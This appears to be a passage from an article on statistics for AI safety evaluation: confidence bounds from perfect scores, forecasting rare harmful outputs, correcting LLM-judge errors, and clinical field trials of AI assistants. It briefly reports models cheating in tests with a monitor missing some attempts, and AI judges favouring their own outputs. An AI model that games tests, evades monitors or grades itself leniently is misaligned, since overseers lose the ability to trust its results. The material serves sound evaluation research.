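Kaur also calculates how much a perfect score should change an evaluator's mind. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts as one that fails 1% of the time, so a perfect score is strong evidence for the lower rate. When the two candidate rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, and a perfect score is very weak evidence for the lower one.

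These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would give only as much information as about 150 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise to roughly 2%.

Comparing two models is harder still. Kaur estimates that it takes 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The four measures also behave differently from one another when there are few failures, as the table below shows for tests of 1,000 items.

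| Measure | Baseline fails 5, other model fails 0 | Neither model fails |
|---|---|---|
| ARR | 0.005 | 0 |
| Relative risk | 0 | Undefined |
| Cohen's h | 0.14 | 0 |
| NNT | 200 | Infinite |

The second model's true failure rate could be 0.3%, even though a relative risk of zero suggests complete protection. The usual confidence interval for a ratio doesn't work here either, because its formula divides by the number of failures. To avoid zeros, Williams and colleagues add half a failure to each model's count and one to each number of trials. This gives a relative risk of 0.09 in the middle column and 1 in the last. These values are easier to work with but depend heavily on the added half.

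When neither model fails, the ARR is zero, but the models may still differ in safety. The Newcombe–Wilson interval runs from −0.38 to 0.38 percentage points, so replacing the baseline could prevent or cause up to one failure per 260 items.

The upper bound also applies only to requests like those on the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 real user queries and found that prompts within a benchmark were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, though, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send. Even so, GPT-5.4 scored perfectly on extremism in Challenging Prompts while its extremist replies in real use increased.

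### Forecasting rare failures

A service that handles billions of messages will have failures too rare for any ordinary test to find. Even a simulation using a million real conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

How often the tested situation arises in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to the danger from determined users, who can keep trying until a request works. If each independent attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 automated attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A number needed to treat calculated per message can therefore make the threat look negligible.

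Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before they happen. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording whether the query produces it. A query that never produces the behaviour in an ordinary test might still have a one in 10,000 chance of doing so.

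Jones and colleagues then fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set to estimate how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Each time the number of queries rises tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink towards zero by a constant factor. Suppose the most dangerous query in a typical set of 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. If the pattern continues, the exponent is about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000, giving probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

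The method was tested on Claude models from 2024 with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

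Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. The forecasts remained accurate, but sampling enough answers to measure a very small probability takes a lot of compute.

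*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling, which estimates a model's rate of harmful answers from far fewer samples than direct sampling needs. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and collects answers from this altered version. It then weights each answer by how much more or less likely the original model would be to produce it.

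An evaluator could use such estimates to calculate an ARR between two models that both score perfectly on an ordinary benchmark. The uncertainty would be large, since a tenfold error in either rate could reverse the comparison. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries, and that users do not adapt to the model's replies. A determined attacker would adapt, so the real danger could be higher than the forecast.

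## How grading errors change each measure

Large benchmarks usually use an LLM judge, which misses some real failures and flags some acceptable answers as failures. The same judge can give a nearly correct NNT and a useless relative risk, or the reverse, depending on which error is more common and how rare failures are.

### From true rates to observed rates

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The observed failure rate combines the failures it catches with its false alarms:

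observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags good and bad answers equally often. (Many papers on LLM judges treat a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps the names "sensitivity" and "specificity" but leaves J the same.)

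If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models, the constant term disappears when we subtract one observed rate from the other:

observed ARR = J × true ARR

The observed gap is therefore too small, and the observed NNT is the true NNT divided by J. A ratio can't be corrected as simply, because false alarms add the same amount to its numerator and denominator.

### When failures are rare

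Suppose two models truly fail 1.0% and 0.2% of the time. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers, so J is 0.88.

| Measure | True value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline failure rate | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Better model's failure rate | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| ARR | 0.80 points | 0.70 points |
| NNT | 125 | 142 |
| Failure ratio | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy ratio | 1.008 | 1.007 |
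| Cohen's h | 0.11 | 0.045 |

The better model eliminates four fifths of failures, but grading errors make it appear to eliminate only a quarter. The NNT is off by about 14%. Cohen's h falls by more than half, because the false alarms move both rates away from zero, where the arcsine scale is steepest. Detecting the gap would therefore take about 7,800 items per model instead of about 1,300.

The judge flags about 29 of 1,000 answers from the baseline model, of which only 9 are real failures. It flags about 22 of 1,000 from the better model, of which 2 are real. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem in 21 LLM judges that monitor an educational AI product. Once real failures became rare, false alarms far outnumbered them even at a rate of 1%, and overwhelmed the analysts who reviewed the flags.

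If a judge misses half of each model's failures and raises no false alarms, both measured failure rates are halved, so the relative risk stays correct but the NNT doubles. AISI's cheating tests may be close to this case, since AISI thinks its monitor missed some attempts. If the monitor missed half of every model's attempts and flagged nothing wrongly, using Claude Mythos Preview instead of GPT-5.4 would avoid one cheating run in every 8 runs, rather than the measured one in 16.

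### ObjexMT's judge

Kim and colleagues tested the judge, gpt-4.1, on the 300 items that experts labelled for ObjexMT. Its recall was 0.970, so it accepted 97.0% of the statements the experts considered correct. Its precision was 0.824, so 17.6% of the statements it accepted were wrong.

To find J, we also need the share of wrong statements that the judge rejected, which depends on how many of the 300 were truly correct. If half were, the calculation is as follows:

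- The judge accepted 0.970 × 150 ≈ 145.5 correct statements.
- It accepted 145.5/0.824 ≈ 176.6 statements in total, so about 31 of them were wrong.
- It therefore rejected about 119 of the 150 wrong statements, or 79%. This is its specificity if "correct" is the positive result.
- J is 0.970 + 0.793 − 1 ≈ 0.763.

The table corrects the comparison between kimi-k2 and gpt-4.1 on that basis.

| Measure | As graded | Corrected |
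|---|---|---|
| kimi-k2's accuracy | 0.612 | 0.53 |
| gpt-4.1's accuracy | 0.490 | 0.37 |
| ARR | 0.122 | 0.160 |
| NNT | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Failure ratio | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy ratio | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Cohen's h | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Here, correcting for grading errors hardly changes the failure ratio but changes the NNT by a quarter, the opposite of the example with rare failures. This judge mostly errs by accepting wrong statements, and failures are common enough that its few false alarms matter little. The correction widens the gap between the models, but it also makes both look considerably worse.

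The corrected NNT would be 6.8 if 40% of the 300 items were truly correct and 5.4 if 60% were. A share near one half is plausible, because about 47% would be truly correct if the judge accepted the calibration items from each dataset as often as it accepted the six models' answers overall.

The other assumptions are harder to check. Kim and colleagues chose the 300 items by adaptive importance sampling, which picks some items more often than others, so the precision and recall may not describe the whole benchmark. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), for example, oversampled risky translations. A panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, but after reweighting, the estimate for the full collection was 2.9%. Kim and colleagues also chose the judge's threshold to fit the same 300 items, which probably makes its agreement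 with the experts look slightly better than it is. The correction also assumes the same error rates for every model.

ObjexMT's judge is not unusually poor. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) checked a safety judge against one author's labels for 200 responses. The published agreement, precision and recall imply that the judge caught 73 of 96 failures and wrongly flagged 17 of 104 acceptable responses. Its J is about 0.60, so a measured NNT of 20 would correspond to a true NNT of about 12.

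### Judges that treat models differently

If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the constant term no longer cancels, and the observed gap can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. In the example with rare failures, suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of the baseline's good answers but 3% of the better model's. The observed failure rates become 2.9% and 3.2%, so the better model appears to cause one extra failure per 340 items.

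*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered MMLU-Pro's biology questions. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen according to the answer key, but 12.7 points less accurate according to the judge. The true NNT was 21 in Gemma's favour, while the NNT calculated from the judge's decisions was 8 in Qwen's favour. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's.

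The 95% interval for the observed gap ran from −17.3 to −7.9 points, so a significance test would have appeared to support the wrong conclusion. On the mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the same judge produced a statistically significant gap of 4.6 points.

ObjexMT is open to this problem because gpt-4.1 graded its own statements as well as those of other models. Suppose it accepted 20.7% of kimi-k2's wrong statements, as in the calculation above, but 30.7% of its own. The true NNT would then be 3.9. If it accepted only 10.7% of its own, the NNT would be 11.5. So if gpt-4.1 favoured its own statements, the published table understates kimi-k2's lead. A much smaller bias could explain the 1.5-point gap between gpt-4.1 and Qwen3. If the two models were equally good, gpt-4.1 would produce that gap by accepting about 2.3 percentage points more of its own wrong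 statements than of Qwen3's.

### Do judges favour themselves?

Some model judges favor their own outputs by a large margin. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge one another's work, including programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Running a program shows whether it passes each test, so the researchers could count how often a judge marked a failed test as passed.

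GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but close to 1 for several other judges. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy does not rule out a strong bias.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of judges, and the smallest Gemma model overrated itself by almost 11. If the scores were shares of items passed, a 4-point bias would create an apparent NNT of 25 between two equally good models. In a separate test of instruction following, a majority vote of five judges from different companies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

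*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a reasonable objection to such measurements. A model tends to fail on questions it finds hard, and it may grade answers to those questions badly whichever model wrote them. A fair test compares its verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on an equally capable model's wrong answers to the same questions. Pombal and colleagues used a looser control, grouping programs by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the original figure, but probably not all of it.

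The direction of the bias also varies. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, 9 were harsher on them and 3 showed almost no bias. Judges don't always favour models from their own family either. When Fiedler used Gemma 4 31B as the judge for the biology questions, Gemma 3 scored 11.5 points below Qwen, nearly as large a gap as with Mistral as the judge. An evaluator cannot safely guess the size or sign of the bias from the judge's name, and has to measure it with human labels or an answer key for both models.

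### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Solving the formula for observed rates gives their estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/J

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have graded. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate is

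SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + f² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − f)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀)/J

where p is the observed failure rate on n items, f is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and people have labelled m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable answers. More test items shrink only the first term. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals from raw judge scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

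The correction can require many labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, and the observed accuracy is 30%, it takes about 200 labels to get an interval less than 10 points wide. They save some labels by starting with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then concentrating on the kind that adds more to the uncertainty.

When failures are rare, the number of labelled answers needed to correct for grading errors depends on the measure. In the earlier example with true rates of 1.0% and 0.2%, suppose people label 100 failures and 100 acceptable answers. The baseline's corrected failure rate still has a standard error of at least 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Reducing it to 0.2 points would take about 6,200 labelled acceptable answers. But if the judge's errors are the same for both models,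 correcting the ARR requires only J, and the same 200 labels determine J to within about 7%. An evaluator could therefore report a corrected NNT with some confidence, subject to the usual sampling error, even when a corrected relative risk would be almost meaningless. Finding 100 failures is also difficult when only one answer in 100 is a failure.

Sometimes it is better to use the human labels without a judge. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge recognises correct and incorrect answers equally well, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the same number of human labels alone. Even a judge that is right 95% of the time helps only when the true failure rate is between about 6% and 94%, and the rates on many safety benchmarks fall outside that range. None of the seven judges the researchers tested on Chatbot Arena, a website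 where people vote on pairs of model answers, met the condition.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's average and subtracts its average error on a labelled sample. Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers as failures. In a random sample of 500 other answers, it flags 11%, and people find that 8% are failures. The judge overstates the failure rate by three percentage points in the sample, so the PPI estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%.

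A refinement called PPI++ decides how far to trust the judge:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

In the example, the estimate is 8% + λ × 1%. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The method uses the λ that minimises the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. The Rogan–Gladen estimator doesn't reduce a poor judge's weight in this way, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error.

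Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. They compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using human labels for about 10% of the 414 to 494 votes per pair. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the possible range from 0 to 1. In some comparisons, the interval from the raw judge scores missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges seem to have contributed very little.

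### When corrections fail

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator despite its wide intervals, because PPI requires labelled answers that are representative of the test. If the calibration set has a different share of failures from the test set, PPI is biased, but Rogan–Gladen is not, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Evaluators can therefore calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for new models only if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same for each model.

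Fiedler shows how badly this can go. If an evaluator corrects model A's failure rate f with a sensitivity and specificity measured on model B, the corrected rate is wrong by

(f × difference in sensitivity − (1 − f) × difference in specificity)/J

where each difference is A's value minus B's, and J is B's. For rare failures the second term dominates, and a difference of one point in specificity shifts the corrected rate by more than one point. On the biology questions, where Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, the results with Mistral Large as the judge were as follows.

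| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Reusing Qwen's calibration made the error worse. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the lead at three times its true size, perhaps partly because of an unlucky split between calibration and test questions. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval. Fiedler also recommends making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

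*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents. A judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories (records of an agent's steps) it reads, so they don't generally carry over from one agent to another. The paper recommends correcting a score only when the calibration data cover the agent in question, and otherwise reporting a range of possible values. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of AI agents that handle transactions, argues that evaluators should use a measured miss rate to correct the reported quality, rather than just report both.

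Correcting for grading errors also makes real differences easier to miss. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used language models to label texts for 37 social science tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the strongest models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and mistakes were most common when the true p-value was near 0.05. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave a false positive rate of about 10%. By analogy, a safety team comparing two similar models may find that the corrected interval for the difference includes zero.

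All these methods assume the reference labels are correct. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against source passages, reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by hand. In 22 cases the judge had found a real error that the reference label did not cover, in 2 the label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. An evaluator who calibrated the judge on those labels would have underestimated its specificity, and the correction would then have removed real failures from the results.

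## Benchmark effects and effects measured in real use

Even a perfectly graded benchmark measures only a model's answers. To learn what happens when people use those answers, researchers have to study the people too. The best examples of such studies so far come from medicine, where researchers can compare care given with an AI assistant to ordinary care and count errors or sick patients.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

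Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. In 2025 Penda tested AI Consult, a tool that sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red shows a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

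*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, although its totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to use the tool. After some departures, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They rated four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

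The table shows the results after an initial month in which clinicians got used to the tool. The relative reductions and NNTs are the published figures, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | NNT | Error rate without AI | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 | 28% | 8.8 points |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 | 35% | 3.6 points |
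| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 | 35% | 5.5 points |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 | 57% | 7.2 points |

Treatment has a smaller relative reduction than diagnosis but a better NNT, because treatment errors were much more common to begin with. Removing 12.7% of the errors from 57% of visits prevents more errors than removing 16.0% from 35% of visits:

- Diagnosis: 1/(0.345 × 0.160) ≈ 18.1
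- Treatment: 1/(0.566 × 0.127) ≈ 13.9

OpenAI announced the study's results as a 16% reduction in diagnostic errors and a 13% reduction in treatment errors. Someone who read only those figures would probably conclude that the tool helped more with diagnosis.

The published NNTs have no confidence intervals. If we treat the error rates without AI as exact, the intervals for the relative reductions correspond to NNTs of about 12 to 42 for diagnosis and 10 to 26 for treatment, so chance could explain which of the two is lower. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between clinics and for each clinician seeing many patients, the reduction in history-taking errors fell to 25.3%, which would raise the NNT from 11.3 to about 14. The reduction in investigation errors was no longer statistically significant, and the other two results hardly changed.

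These NNTs support a stronger claim than a benchmark's NNT does. Penda's 13.9 is measured in visits by real patients, with about the usual mix of problems for the clinic, and the comparison is with clinicians working on their own. ObjexMT's NNT of 8.2 for kimi-k2 against gpt-4.1 looks better, but it is measured in test dialogues. However, the Penda study cannot help anyone choose between two models, because it tested only one.

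Even here, scaling up requires care. Korom and colleagues multiply their results by Penda's 400,000 visits a year and estimate that the tool would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors and 29,000 treatment errors annually. But the study excluded some kinds of visit, such as requests for over-the-counter medicine, and only 60% of visits during the study period were eligible. The 400,000 figure seems to include the excluded kinds, since Penda recorded 87,931 visits in the study's 79 days, a rate of about 406,000 a year. Counting only eligible visits gives about 13,000 diagnostic errors and 17,000 treatment errors a year.

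### The same model with different effects

In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% and diagnostic errors by 6.4%. Later, it reduced them by 12.7% and 16.0%, respectively. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so its score on a medical benchmark could not have predicted the change.

Penda had made the software faster, adjusted its prompts, appointed clinicians to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how often they left a red warning unresolved. At first, clinicians with the tool finished 35% to 40% of visits with at least one red warning unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where the software ran but clinicians couldn't see it. The share later fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it.

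Korom and colleagues conclude that this active support made the tool more effective. That is plausible, but the error rates are only weak evidence for it. If we treat the two periods as independent, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.07 for treatment errors and 0.18 for diagnosis errors. The reduction in investigation errors was slightly smaller in the later period.

### What the graders saw

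Korom and colleagues repeated the analysis with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, as graders.

| Relative reduction in errors | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

Effects were larger in the models' assessments than in the physicians', especially for history-taking and treatment. Applying GPT-4.1's relative reduction for treatment to the physicians' baseline rate would give an NNT of about 8 instead of 14.

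Korom and colleagues suggest a reason to distrust the larger figures. Clinicians with AI Consult had revised their notes in response to one language model before another graded the notes, so they may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly. Both graders agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another, but an accurate grader can still favour one group.

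The physicians' ratings have a milder form of the same weakness. The physicians read notes without seeing patients, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be better record-keeping, particularly for history-taking, where the effect was largest. The physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. If their mistakes were random and equally common in both groups, those mistakes would have made the effect look too small.

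OpenAI made the model under test, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI. Random assignment and blinded raters offer some protection against bias, but an independent trial was desirable.

### Patient outcomes and the randomised trial

Penda called patients eight days after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better (p = 0.234). The ARR is 0.5 percentage points (95% interval about −0.1 to 1.1), which gives an NNT of 200.

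The relative reduction is about 12%, close to the 12.7% for treatment errors. The study could not distinguish this reduction from chance because few patients were still unwell and only about 39% responded. Reliably detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8% would take roughly 24,000 responses per group, but the study had fewer than 8,000.

Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed.

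*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, describes a later test of patient outcomes that was smaller but more rigorous. A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and the trial enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study.

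The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided whether the treatment had failed.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). These raw counts slightly favour ordinary care, with an NNH of about 650. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour (interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment presumably matters this much because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other.

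The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the interval runs from 13 fewer to one more. As an NNT, that is

NNTB 200 (NNTH 1,000 to ∞ to NNTB 77)

Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would be an NNT of 100. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They also warn that observing no difference in rare, serious events is not evidence of equal safety.

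The trial did find that clinicians wrote better notes with the tool. Expert reviewers had higher odds of rating their diagnoses appropriate (odds ratio 1.74) and their treatment plans appropriate (1.71). Both studies therefore found clear improvements in what clinicians wrote but not in how patients fared. The tool may prevent errors that seldom matter within two weeks, improve the notes more than the care, or help patients too little for either study to detect.

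The model cost four cents per patient. If the tool does prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, it is cheap, at about $8 per failure avoided, not counting other running costs.

### NOHARM and its number needed to harm

Benchmarks can also use real medical cases without involving the patients. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, experts rated how much harm would follow from taking or omitting each of many possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A model's advice fails a case if it contains at least one error that could cause severe harm. In the first version of the study, about three quarters of the severe errors were omissions.

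That version reports a number needed to harm for each of 31 models, but defines it as the reciprocal of the model's failure rate, not of a difference between two rates. The last column below compares each model with a "no intervention" policy that only reassures the patient.

| | Cases with a severe error | Published NNH | NNT against no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 8.7% | 11.5 | 5 |
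| Worst model | 22.2% | 4.5 | 16 |
| No intervention | 28.6% | 3.5 | |

Compared with doing nothing, the worst model avoids a severe error in one case out of 16, even though its NNH of 4.5 makes it look harmful. The alternative to an AI model's advice is usually a doctor's, so a comparison with doctors would be more useful to patients. The first version tested ten physicians without AI on 30 of the cases, and the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than they did on a combined safety measure.

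The current version, from July 2026, has 1,100 tasks: the original cases and ten altered versions of each. It reports failure rates directly, which is clearer. The rates range from 2.9% to 24.6% across models, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Wu and colleagues caution that these rates describe a selected set of cases and are not rates of harm in real clinics.

The new version also includes a randomised study of 101 physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources such as internet searches, two with a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. An automated grader scored all 606 plans by the same standards as the models' answers.

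Access to the AI assistant improved the physicians' plans modestly, but the plans still scored below the assistant's own, partly because the physicians left out good advice it had given them. The physicians also had good ideas of their own, so adding all the assistant's recommendations to their plans would, in theory, have produced higher scores than the assistant achieved alone. A benchmark comparison between GPT-5.4 and an unaided physician would therefore have overstated what the assistant achieved in practice, and would not have measured what the two could have achieved together.

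### Good answers that did not help the public

The gap was much wider for people without medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search.

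The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Model | Model alone | Mentioned in the chat | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

About a quarter of the answers were lost because the models did worse in conversation than when they had the whole scenario. At least another third were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer.

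The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used AI. At success rates around 30% to 35%, this odds ratio corresponds to a gap of about 13 percentage points, so giving people a chatbot had an NNH of seven or eight on this task. There is no sign of a harmful effect in the models' own scores.

Differences between the models shrank too. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 48.8%, for an ARR of 15.9 points and an NNT of 6. Participants who used either model chose correctly about as often as the control group. The published test statistics imply that the two groups of users differed by at most about three points. Llama 3's lead over Command R+ in naming conditions reversed in conversation, though this could be due to chance.

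Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how participants did. Simulated users, played by a language model, did better than real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real participants.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone who is really ill might make more effort. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details. But showing this would require testing them with people, since the models in the study already did well when tested alone.

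### The same design in misuse research

Safety researchers also worry that a model may be too helpful to people who want to cause harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift", which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what ordinary tools already allow.

They recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Bean and colleagues' study and the NOHARM study roughly follow this pattern. Experiments on dangerous tasks would be unethical, so participants would work on safe substitutes, and researchers would have to show that success on the substitute predicts success on similar tasks.

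The main measure is a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people alone

If performance is a success rate, U has the same weaknesses as the accuracy ratio. It hides the baseline rate, and it cannot reach 5 if more than 20% of people succeed unaided. If nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. Reporting both success rates alongside U would avoid these problems. In Bean and colleagues' study, U was about 0.7 for naming a condition.

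Missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm in safety evaluation, so Vaccaro and colleagues ask for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, instead of the usual 80%, which takes about two thirds more participants. They also want researchers who find no significant uplift to test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, because a small study can easily miss a large effect.

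### From an answer to an outcome

For a better answer to prevent harm, several things have to go right after the model has been chosen:

1. Someone asks the model and tells it the relevant facts.
2. They notice its answer.
3. They believe it.
4. They act on it.
5. The mistake they avoid would otherwise have caused harm.

People often fail to open an AI tool or to give it enough information at the start. An earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves, reached only about 60% of visits. In Bean and colleagues' study, 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with a message that left out important details.

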